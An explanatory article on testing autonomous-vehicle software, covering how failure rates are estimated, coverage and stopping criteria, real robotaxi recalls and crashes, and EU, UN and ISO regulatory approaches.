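Some researchers try to prove that the true failure rate is below a certain value, even if they can't determine the exact rate. In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), Arief, Cen and colleagues compare such a "certifiable" method with one that gives a single best estimate. They warn that underestimates of rare failures are dangerous and extremely hard to detect.

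The certifiable method relies on the assumption that if the vehicle fails in one scenario, it also fails in every scenario that is at least as severe in all respects. For a cut-in, greater severity could mean a smaller gap and a larger speed difference. A vehicle that fails with a gap of 5 metres must then also fail with a gap of 4 metres if everything else is equal or worse.

The same assumption makes each passed test more informative. If the vehicle copes with a gap of 4 metres and a speed difference of 5 m/s, it must also cope with any wider gap at the same or a smaller speed difference. The tester marks all these milder scenarios as safe and treats the rest as possibly dangerous. A neural network learns a boundary around the possibly dangerous area, and the tester sets it cautiously so that every scenario outside it has already been marked as safe.

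The program then finds the most likely scenario in each part of the dangerous area and concentrates tests around each one, so that the tests don't all fall in one failure region. The estimate includes scenarios that have not been proved safe, so it is an upper limit on the failure rate. In the example with two regions, a tester might learn that the rate was at most three in a million, which is higher than the true rate but still correct as an upper limit.

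The proof fails if the assumption about severity is false. If the software misclassifies a car cutting in 9 metres ahead as still in the next lane, the vehicle could pass at 4 metres and fail at 9. The method would mark the 9-metre cut-in as safe because the vehicle had passed a harder test, and its upper limit on the crash rate could be too low. Apollo's confusion of two cars side by side is hard to fit into a severity scale, since neither car's position is simply more severe than the other's.

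An upper limit is also a poor way to compare two vehicles. If one has a limit of three in a million and the other four, the second may still be safer. Arief and colleagues developed a version that uses the network's best estimate of the dangerous area instead of a conservative boundary. For a cut-in with another car close behind, it needed 43 times fewer samples than ordinary simulation to estimate the failure rate within 10%. For a program that recognises traffic signs, it was over 600 times more efficient. But this version lacks the guarantee, and its estimate can miss a failure region that the network never learned.

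### Hollander's objection and his substitute

In Foretellix's *Estimating the residual risk of ADAS / AV*, Hollander accepts importance sampling for some risks, such as those of automatic braking for pedestrians. If the vehicle brakes late, it may hit the pedestrian, and if it brakes early, the car behind may hit it. The danger changes gradually with speed and distance, and the tester knows which quantities matter and how often each combination occurs.

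He doesn't think the rest of the residual risk (the harm the vehicle would still cause after testing and fixing stop) can be estimated automatically. That remainder includes the risk from the software, hardware and specification bugs he calls unexpected.

The weighting formula works for sudden failures as well as gradual ones, but sudden ones are hard to find, because a bug that causes no near misses gives an adaptive search nothing to follow. If a bug depends on something the simulator leaves out, there is also no p(x) to put into the formula. Hollander is right on these points, but his boundary is less clear than he suggests, because the OpenPilot evaluation found a planning flaw that nobody had listed. It probably found the flaw because glare was one of the parameters and the time to collision guided the search.

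To show that other risks can't be ignored, Hollander cites a study of about 500 bugs reported in Apollo and Autoware. Most were logic errors, software crashes and similar problems. He notes that the bugs came from an early stage of development. A bug count also doesn't show what share of accidents the bugs would cause.

His substitute starts with the bugs that testers have just found:

1. Test with an efficient bug-finding method and keep adapting it.
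2. Wait until the rate of new bugs falls below a chosen threshold.
3. Take the bugs from, say, the last two weeks.
4. For each one, estimate how often it would have caused harm on the road, and how much, if nobody had fixed it.
5. Add up these risks and multiply by "some healthy factor".

The following numbers are invented. They can be compared with Hollander's figure of about 7 deaths per billion kilometres for human drivers in the United States:

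| Bug found in the last two weeks | Times it would occur per billion km | Chance of a death each time | Deaths per billion km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes late for a narrow cut-in | 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Overlooks a cyclist after the switch to automatic driving | 20 | 2% | 0.4 |
| Misreads a road worker's stop sign | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |

The total is 0.7, and multiplying it by a factor of 3 gives 2.1 deaths per billion kilometres, well below the human rate. If the cyclist bug would occur 200 times instead of 20, the result with the same factor is 12.9. If the original frequencies are right but the assessor prefers a factor of 10, the result is 7, the same as for human drivers. Either the frequency estimate or the choice of factor could decide whether the company releases the vehicle.

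Estimating the frequencies is difficult because the conditions behind a bug are often related. An engineer might know how often it rains, how often it is dark and how often the vehicle meets a cyclist. Multiplying the three would probably overestimate how often they coincide, since many cyclists avoid riding on rainy nights. Treating the conditions as unrelated would underestimate the risk for other combinations, such as rain and worn road markings that are hard to see when wet.

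The factor is even harder to justify. Suppose 100 bugs of equal risk remain, and each has a 2% chance of being found in two weeks. The testers will find two on average and leave 98, so the correct factor is 49. If each bug had a 50% chance of being found, the correct factor would be 1. The factor depends on how much of the remaining risk the testers can find in two weeks, which they don't know. It also changes if they use twice as many computers.

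Planting known bugs could provide some evidence. If the testers find 20% of the planted bugs in two weeks, a factor of about 4 might be reasonable, provided the real bugs are equally hard to find. Hollander mentions this technique but warns that it has limits.

He also admits that the procedure depends on human judgement. When he first proposed it, in Foretellix's *About faults and bugs*, he answered "Maybe" to the question of whether anyone could estimate software failure rates this way, and he knew of nobody who did it for autonomous vehicles.

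Software researchers have tried using statistics instead of a chosen factor. *STADS* (2018) treats the discoveries in a test campaign like species in an ecological survey, and uses those made so far to estimate how many remain. Its preliminary experiments gave good estimates even for a fuzzer that adapts its tests to earlier results. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* finds that estimators designed for non-adaptive testing substantially underestimate the risk when the fuzzer adapts, so an engineer who relies on them might stop far too early. Hollander's procedure may have the same problem, because he recommends adapting the tests and then waiting for discoveries to become rare.

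These estimates also don't give a crash rate, because they measure the chance that the next test reveals a bug, and a skewed test is not a typical kilometre of driving. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) calls this chance the residual risk, and uses the chance that the next test runs new code as its upper limit. That limit would be hard to apply to a neural network, which can run the same code for every image and still misinterpret one of them.

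### Faults that appear only as a raised rate

Hollander's list of recent bugs leaves out faults that don't make any individual run fail, such as lane drifts that become ten times as frequent on hilly roads with the sun ahead. In his 2016 post, he assumes that one drift every 100 miles is acceptable.

An overall drift rate can hide a much higher rate on a few roads. Suppose a vehicle drifts ten times per 100 miles on hilly roads with the sun ahead, and once per 100 miles elsewhere. If those hilly roads make up 1% of driving, the overall rate is 1.09 drifts per 100 miles instead of 1, and a tester would need over 40,000 miles of expected driving to distinguish the two rates with 95% confidence. Testing only on those roads would produce about ten drifts in 100 miles. If the true rate there were one per 100 miles, that many drifts would occur by chance only once in about 9 million attempts. Skewing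 the tests therefore reveals the problem in far fewer miles, provided the tester suspects those conditions.

A small increase in how often a vehicle makes mistakes can matter because accidents often need two mistakes. Two vehicles with the same software might be driving in neighbouring lanes and collide if they drift towards each other at the same moment. If each is 10 times as likely to drift on hilly roads with the sun ahead, and the drifts are otherwise independent, the collision is 100 times as likely in those conditions. If those conditions make up 1% of driving, they almost double the number of such collisions, although each vehicle drifts only 9% more often overall.

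Hollander suggests dividing driving into a fixed set of conditions and keeping a separate count for each. For example, hilly or flat roads, sun ahead or not, and three speed ranges make 12 combinations. The tester can simulate each combination as much as necessary and still obtain the overall crash rate by multiplying each combination's rate by its share of real driving and adding the results.

Eight more yes-or-no conditions would raise the number of combinations from 12 to 3,072. If the tester simulated 100 miles in each and the vehicle had no fault, about 11 combinations would still show five or more drifts by chance. The tester would have to retest the suspicious combinations before asking an engineer to look for a cause.

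If nobody recorded the sun's position, no table of conditions will reveal the fault. Hollander proposes recording many details of every run, using machine learning to look for conditions in which drifts are frequent, and then running more simulations under those conditions. He calls this an open research problem and says the search needs many samples and must be repeated for every software release.

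An engineer who tests automatic transmissions described a more modest approach in a reply to the post. The engineer's team uses its skewed tests to check whether a new release breaks the quality limits much more often than the previous one did, and doesn't try to calculate probabilities from them. This comparison can show that an update has made something worse even if nobody knows how common the test conditions are on the road, but it can't reveal a fault that both releases share.

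## What do failures on public roads show about the testing?

A failure on a public road means that the developer's tests missed the bug, or that the developer knew about it and put the vehicle on the road anyway. The failure doesn't show which distribution the tests came from, and Waymo's recall reports don't describe the tests its software passed before release. The reports do give enough detail to judge whether a skewed test could have caught the failure. Such a test can catch it only if the generator can produce the conditions that led to it and the checker flags the vehicle's behaviour as wrong.

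### An update that affected school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and stay stopped. In September 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began to stop for such buses and then drive on too early. Waymo explained the cause to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature to keep the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the robotaxi as an obstruction to the bus and moved it out of the way.

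School buses stop every school day, and driving past a stopped bus is a familiar risk, but the interaction between the old feature and the new predictions was unexpected. Waymo's engineers found it in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. They updated all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Simulating expected driving might have revealed this bug. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one scenario in 20,000 contains a stopped school bus and that the new release fails in one of every 20 of those. A tester would need about 1.2 million scenarios of expected driving for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, or 59 scenarios that all contain a stopped school bus. Either way, the checker would have to test whether the car stayed stopped until the bus withdrew its signals. A checker that reported only collisions would probably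 have found nothing, and one that checked only whether the car had stopped would have passed the release.

Austin's school district counted five more violations after Waymo sent it a letter on 5 November with reassurances about the updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo didn't finish installing the fix until 17 November, so those five violations don't prove that the fix failed.

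A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A robotaxi in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A simulation in which the assistant always answers correctly cannot produce this failure, whatever traffic it includes.

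In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the fix (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The fix may have been incomplete, or the later incidents may have had other causes.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software made of her:

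| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
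| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a pedestrian crossing.

The car had enough room to stop. It was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it needed only about 42 metres even within the software's limits for non-emergency braking. When the software finally recognised the danger, another rule made it wait one second before braking, because Uber was worried about false alarms. The human operator was supposed to intervene, but she had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

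Hollander counts a woman walking a bicycle across a dark road among his rare dangers, but Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside marked crossings, and Uber trained them to watch for this. The combination of darkness and a pedestrian with a bicycle may have been rare, but Uber's system was not designed to account for people crossing outside marked crossings, which is common. Ordinary simulated driving could have exposed this gap if the simulated pedestrians crossed the road as real ones do.

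A test that bypassed the sensors could have missed this failure. The software could sometimes predict such a crossing when it consistently classified somebody as a pedestrian, so a simulator that always supplied the correct label would have made the prediction easier. A test skewed toward failures could instead change the label repeatedly while the pedestrian crossed.

Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked without the one-second delay. Uber also kept the Volvo's own emergency braking switched on. It then simulated the crash with the new software, which recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. The simulation covered one concrete scenario, and the engineers already knew what had gone wrong in it, so the result is weak evidence about other crossings.

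### Closed lanes and a hidden police officer

Waymo's researchers had listed construction zones among the difficult situations they looked for in the company's driving logs. But in April 2026, six Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway works, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard, or both.

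These 13 events could have come from one or two bugs. Cars with the same software may meet the same closure within hours and make the same mistake. A tester would need to simulate cones with another hazard to find the error in priorities, since the car might pass a test with cones alone. Hollander's mixing procedure includes such pairs fairly early. The checker is also simple to write, because the tester decides which simulated lane is closed.

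In June, Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and made the cars slow down when they detected a possible zone. In the autumn, three of its robotaxis entered a construction closure on Route 101, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo suspended its freeway service in other states too. If the June repair was incomplete, this case contradicts the assumption in Frankl and colleagues' model that one fix removes the whole failure region.

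On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes and another over police officers directing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The second recall followed a crash on 8 May. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that a robotaxi stopped on an officer's signal, lost sight of the officer behind crossing traffic, and moved forward into another vehicle. This failure also required two conditions, an officer directing traffic and a blocked view, so a simulation in which the officer stayed visible would not have exposed it.

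### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this defect, in which the vehicle may slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

Floods are uncommon but familiar, and the software had detected this one but did not respond correctly. A tester could find such a failure by simulating water of various depths, with a checker that specified when the car had to stop. A search guided by the distance to other vehicles would have no distances to use on an empty road, and a checker that rewarded slowing down might even score the behaviour as cautious.

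Waymo first responded, on the same day, by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This shrinks the operational design domain, so it lowers the failure rate even though the bug is still in the software. The benefit depends on how well Waymo can predict where roads will flood. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News.

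### Thousands of dark traffic lights

In December 2025, robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street during a San Francisco power failure that affected as many as 130,000 customers, as Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports. Waymo had planned for a single dark traffic light. Its cars treat the junction as a four-way stop and sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited in the road.

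The same procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. A backlog appears quite suddenly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. If the assistants can answer 40 requests a minute, they can keep up with 30. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request has to wait five minutes. (These rates are invented.)

Simulating one robotaxi at a time would not reveal this problem, no matter how often the tester switched off the lights. The simulation would need many robotaxis that share the same assistants and affect one another, and a checker that measured how long they blocked the road. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which makes it harder to clear the streets if the company handles each car separately.

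Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional power cuts so they could proceed with less hesitation. It also revised its emergency procedures.

### Low crash rates beside repeated failures

Waymo reports that its cars have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In the statement announcing the school-bus recall, quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company's chief safety officer claimed that its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians is 12 times lower than that of human drivers.

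These claims can be true even though the failures were real. The school-bus and construction-zone recalls involved no reported collisions, so those incidents added nothing to the crash rate. Even a bug that causes crashes may barely change that rate. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over some distance and the robotaxis have 20. If a new bug causes one more, the reduction falls from 80% to 79%, although the bug accounts for almost 5% of the fleet's injury crashes.

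The comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo itself, and it depends on choosing drivers who face similar roads and counting crashes in the same way. Waymo describes its human benchmarks as statistically comparable. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) gives some independent support for the trend, though not for the percentages. The newspaper's own analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. The number of accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles still tripled in a year because the company had put more cars on the road.

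By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. That is enough to study injuries, but short of the 275 million miles without a death in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

Waymo opened its freeway service only in 2025, so most of those miles probably came from other roads. The total also combines many software versions, while the school-bus bug lasted about two months. An average over all the miles is weak evidence of how the current version handles a closed freeway lane.

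### The kinds of bug in driving software

Recalls cover only failures that reached the public. For a wider view, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, examined bugs that developers had fixed in Apollo and Autoware by mid-2019. They counted 499, including 45 duplicates, and sorted them by symptom:

| Symptom | Share of bugs |
|---|---|
| Wrong driving, such as errors in speed, path or lane position | 28% |
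| Software that would not build or install | 16% |
| Logic errors outside the other categories | 11% |
| Software crashes | 11% |
| Wrong documentation | 10% |
| Display errors | 8% |
| Other or unreported | 16% |

The logic errors and software crashes that Hollander emphasised make up only 22% of the total. Adding all the driving errors brings the share to just over half. About a quarter concerns building the software or its documentation, where simulated traffic is of little use.

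Of the 140 driving bugs, 90 were in the planning software, which decides where the car should go. This supports Hollander's view that tests without simulated sensors can find many bugs, though such tests could have missed the one in Tempe.

The counts also depend on what developers look for. Apollo had 100 of the driving bugs and Autoware 40, but Garcia and colleagues suggest that Apollo's developers may have concentrated more on finding and fixing them. The reports for only five bugs in the whole set explicitly mentioned a safety or security problem, although many of the driving bugs were probably dangerous.

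Other collections contain a different mix of bugs. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises a study of 235 bugs in OpenPilot, of which the largest group, 31%, involved the connection to particular car models. In *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025) extended the work on Apollo and Autoware to 1,331 repairs and found that some kinds of bug recur. They included only repairs that changed a single file, which probably excluded many repairs to faulty algorithms. Such repairs averaged 104 lines of code in the earlier study.

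All these counts include only problems that someone recognised and fixed in the code. They would omit a remote assistant's wrong answer, or a flooded road that the company dealt with by changing its maps.

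## How do developers and regulators use the two kinds of test?

European regulators require both kinds of evidence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It requires a manufacturer to show how its vehicle handles a list of scenarios and to set a limit on the residual risk. The suggested limit, given in a footnote, is one death per 10 million hours of driving. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle is no riskier than a comparable service with human drivers.

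Under the rule for failure-free driving, a fleet would need to drive 30 million hours without a death to support that limit with 95% confidence. EU law restricts most types of driverless vehicle to 1,500 new registrations a year. If 1,500 of them drove ten hours a day, they would take about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours, and their software would have to stay the same throughout. A manufacturer can't prove the limit by driving before launch, so it has to rely on simulation and on other reasons to trust the vehicle.

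### A required result for every cut-in

The scenario list works differently, because a listed scenario counts however rare it is. For a cut-in, the vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than:

v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the difference in speed, β is the vehicle's hardest braking (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ is the 0.1 seconds it takes to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds it takes to reach full braking force. Time is measured from when the other car is 30 cm into the lane, and the rule applies only if that car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

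If the other car is 5 m/s slower, the formula gives 0.67 seconds, or a gap of about 3.3 metres. If a vehicle brakes too late to avoid a collision whenever a car cuts in less than 5 metres ahead, a collision at 4 metres would break the rule, but one at 3 metres would be allowed. A bus with standing passengers can't brake as hard, so its limit is about 6 metres.

Manufacturers must also generate scenarios beyond the list to cover critical situations they could reasonably foresee. They should not restrict these scenarios to values already found in databases, which matters because the low-speed recordings from Cologne contained no braking as hard as the UN test requires. If the vehicle depends on remote assistance, the scenarios must include failures of that assistance. These failures presumably include wrong answers, like the one that sent a Waymo robotaxi past a school bus in Austin.

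*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for vehicles that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. These vehicles must avoid every collision with anything in their path, not only those above the time limit. The amendment lists basic tests and lets the approval authority demand more. It does not change the requirement to set a limit on residual risk.

### The United Nations regulation

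A United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted a regulation for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating parties object.

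The rules' main instrument is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its operational design domain. In the negotiation minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after launch than on strict tests with pass marks. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the parallel UN rules, for countries with other approval systems, in much the same way. Neither account includes a required crash rate.

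Manufacturers must measure coverage. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph that requires them to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind their claim to have covered the domain. Another paragraph requires assessors to judge the combined coverage from simulation, test tracks and real roads. UN News (2026) reports that simulators must also meet credibility criteria.

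Foretellix's post is also marketing, and none of the paragraphs it quotes supports its claim that the regulation doesn't accept miles driven as evidence. One of them explicitly includes real-world testing. The requirement to cover foreseeable situations isn't entirely new either, since the EU regulation had it in 2022.

### Standards that developers can follow

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Low sun that blinds a camera is a known hazardous scenario. Developers try to reduce the number of both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and set a criterion for the risk that remains.

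This resembles Hollander's distinction between expected and unexpected bugs, but ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed and are still not good enough. A different standard, ISO 26262, covers ordinary programming errors, such as a bug that appears just after the switch to automatic driving.

ISO 34502 gives guidance on using scenarios to evaluate safety during development. According to *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, from the British standards body BSI, it applies to limited-access highways and excludes misuse and cybersecurity. BSI also publishes a companion standard, ISO 34505, on choosing and prioritising test cases. Its criteria include a scenario's frequency, criticality and complexity, so expected frequency is considered even when testers choose the scenarios.

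UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. It leaves the choice of tests and pass marks to the developer.

| Rule or standard | Coverage of scenarios | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Known hazards, plus a search for unknown ones | Developer sets a criterion for the remaining risk |
| ISO 34502 | Scenarios on limited-access highways | No figure set |
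| UL 4600 | Developer argues that the coverage is sufficient | No figure set |
| EU regulation | Listed scenarios, plus others the manufacturer generates | Manufacturer sets a limit, with one death per 10 million hours suggested |
| UN regulation | Manufacturer sets metrics and targets | No figure reported |

The United States has no equivalent approval test. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases and on verification and validation (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

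### Who looks for the unknown bugs?

Under Hungar's division of labour, regulators covered the risks they could list, and manufacturers had to find the rest. In his 2017 report for Foretellix, Hollander concedes that chip designers already work this way. Standards bodies sometimes supply compliance tests, but designers usually spend only a small part of their effort on passing them and are solely responsible for finding unexpected bugs.

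Chip makers take that responsibility seriously because mistakes have cost them so much. Hollander's example is the FDIV bug, which made Intel's Pentium processor divide some numbers incorrectly in the 1990s. He writes elsewhere that processor designers set aside more than half their budget for verification.

He doubts that the same arrangement will work as well for vehicles. Carmakers also risk lawsuits and damage to their reputations, but he thinks they have a much less clear idea of how much testing is enough. A safety case is useful but hard to measure or compare with a competitor's, and frequent software releases make the comparison harder.

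A carmaker may also have less incentive to find bugs before release because it can fix them afterward. Intel couldn't repair a processor it had already sold, whereas Waymo updated its whole fleet in under two weeks after the school-bus failures. When repairs are that easy, a company loses less by releasing a bug, although other people may be hurt before the repair. Regulators can increase the company's losses, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways, but only after something has gone wrong.

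The newer rules change Hungar's arrangement by having regulators inspect the manufacturer's search as well. In the EU, the manufacturer must document how it generates unlisted scenarios, and the approval authority does spot checks. The manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety even after the authority accepts the remaining risk.

A coverage percentage doesn't establish how much testing is enough if manufacturers choose their own metrics. Two manufacturers could both report 95% coverage even if one divided the gap in a cut-in into four ranges and the other into forty. In 2017, Hollander proposed that a regulator could offer a standard test method, adjustable to each vehicle, for both expected and unexpected bugs. He expected manufacturers to welcome it.

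Regulators can also add scenarios to their own tests. Hollander mentions a catalogue of around 1,500 things that can go wrong with computer vision and suggests turning such catalogues into official scenarios with their own checks. With each addition, regulators would test for a type of failure previously left to the manufacturer's search.

### What developers disclose

Zhao and colleagues report that the industry largely resists proving safety by miles driven, because of the cost and risk, and prefers scenario-based testing as a complement. Developers publish more about their methods than about how they divide their tests between expected driving and the search for failures.

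Waymo's 2020 paper on its safety methodologies describes both kinds of test. Engineers run the software through chosen scenarios and simulate deployments to estimate how a release would perform in the area where it will drive. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022) describes scenarios taken from human crashes, Waymo's own test driving and expert knowledge. The software has to do at least as well as a model of an unimpaired human driver who always has their eyes on the danger. Waymo chose this benchmark and uses it to define good enough performance for each group of scenarios.

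These papers are the company's own account, but they describe procedures that outsiders can criticise. A total such as Waymo's 10 billion simulated miles is less informative, because readers can't tell from it how many of those miles were ordinary driving.

Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, has published the outline of its safety case. The main claims are that the vehicle drives proficiently, fails safely, keeps improving, and withstands misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company is trustworthy. In 2025 Aurora announced that it had completed the case for its first driverless route, in Texas. The outline shows how the company organises its argument, but not how much of the testing was skewed towards finding failures.

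Aurora also advertised about three million miles of supervised driving before that launch. Even if there had been no serious failures, those miles would show, with 95% confidence, only that such failures happen less than once in a million miles. Deaths are far rarer than that even with human drivers, so most of the case for safety has to come from other evidence.

At the Stuttgart symposium in 2017, John Redford of the British developer Five AI proposed looking for bugs by heavily randomising scenarios written by hand or drawn from accident data. His team wanted to measure coverage inside the software as well as on the road. One measure would combine whether a person was there, whether the software reported a person, and how certain it was.

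With three levels of certainty, that makes 12 combinations. The most worrying is when a pedestrian is present but the software is almost sure that nobody is there. A test plan that covers only the pedestrian's speed and position could reach 100% coverage without ever producing that case. Redford didn't claim that Five AI had built all this yet, so this is evidence of what one developer intended. Hollander also asked several simulator vendors how they would randomise scenarios on a large scale, and their most common reply was "Why would you want to do that?"

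### When can testing stop?

A coverage target gives an obvious point at which to stop testing, but reaching it doesn't show how much risk remains. If a vehicle passes 59 tests in each of the cut-in plan's 64 combinations of gap, speed difference and duration, coverage is 100%. But if a bug affects 1% of the scenarios in one combination, there is a 55% chance that all 59 tests of that combination missed it.

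The harm then depends on how common that combination is in real traffic. If it accounts for a fifth of real cut-ins, the vehicle will fail in one cut-in out of 500. If it accounts for one cut-in in 10,000, the vehicle will fail in one out of a million. The coverage report is the same in both cases, so an assessor who wants a failure rate also needs the expected frequency of each combination.

The coverage percentage also depends on how the engineers divide the parameters. If one test is enough to cover a combination, one test in each of the 64 combinations gives full coverage. If the engineers then split every range in half, there are 512 combinations, and the same tests cover only 12.5% of them. Zhao and colleagues give this arbitrariness as one reason why coverage has limited credibility as a rule for when to stop testing.

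Another difficulty is that a developer can test every scenario in a database of recorded traffic and still know little about parts of the operational design domain where nobody recorded any driving. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, address whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the domain.

Stopping when new bugs become rare, as Hollander suggests in his procedure for estimating residual risk, has a different weakness, because new bugs also become rare when the tests have found all those they can reach. Suppose a team testing cut-ins finds 12 new bugs in the first week, then 5, then 1, then none. In the fifth week it adds pedestrians and finds 9 more, although the vehicle is no worse than it was the week before. AV-FUZZER may also have found all the types of crash it could reach when it stopped finding new ones.

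A team can partly guard against this by changing the search before ending it, for example by using different roads, another simulator or a tool that measures danger differently. If each change reveals few new bugs, the low rate becomes stronger evidence.

Some engineers predict future failures by fitting a curve to the failures found so far. Zhao and colleagues warn that nobody can trust these reliability growth models in advance, especially for highly reliable software. Even a model that usually works well for a system can occasionally be badly wrong. Changing the mix of tests makes prediction harder still, because it can make failures more or less frequent even when the software stays the same.

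Zhao and colleagues argue that the decision to stop testing should depend on how much residual risk the assessors will accept, and that the estimate of this risk must include the uncertainty added by the simulator. For deaths, no test budget is large enough to complete that calculation. The EU partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in use after approval. If they departed from the listed scenario parameters, the monitoring data must support the assumptions they made instead.

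### What expected frequencies are still good for

To judge some of its results, a team that runs mostly skewed tests still needs to know how often events are likely to occur in real driving. In his 2019 post for Foretellix, Hollander notes that the right behaviour often depends on what other drivers are likely to do, so the same manoeuvre may deserve very different grades in Boston and Bangalore.

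Suppose a car in the next lane drifts onto the lane marking and the autonomous vehicle brakes firmly. Braking is sensible in a city where 80% of such drifts turn into cut-ins. In a city where only 2% do, the vehicle would brake unnecessarily 49 times out of 50, and the driver behind might run into it each time. A tester can simulate a thousand drifts in a row for either city, but the checker still needs the local rate at which drifts turn into cut-ins to tell good driving from bad.

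Expected frequencies also help engineers decide what to repair first. The table shows three invented bugs found in 10,000 skewed tests. The weights are those used in importance sampling:

| Bug | Failures in the tests | Average weight | Failures per million expected scenarios | Chance of serious injury each time | Serious injuries per million expected scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a stationary lorry in fog | 400 | 0.0001 | 4 | 50% | 2 |
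| Brakes late for a cut-in | 20 | 0.05 | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Hesitates at a junction | 5 | 1 | 500 | 0.01% | 0.05 |

The lorry produces the most failures in the tests but the fewest on the road. If the engineers ranked the failures by expected frequency alone, they would put the hesitation first, though it hurts almost nobody. When they include severity, the lorry comes first again, but its lead over the cut-in is only a factor of two, compared with 20 in the raw count of test failures.

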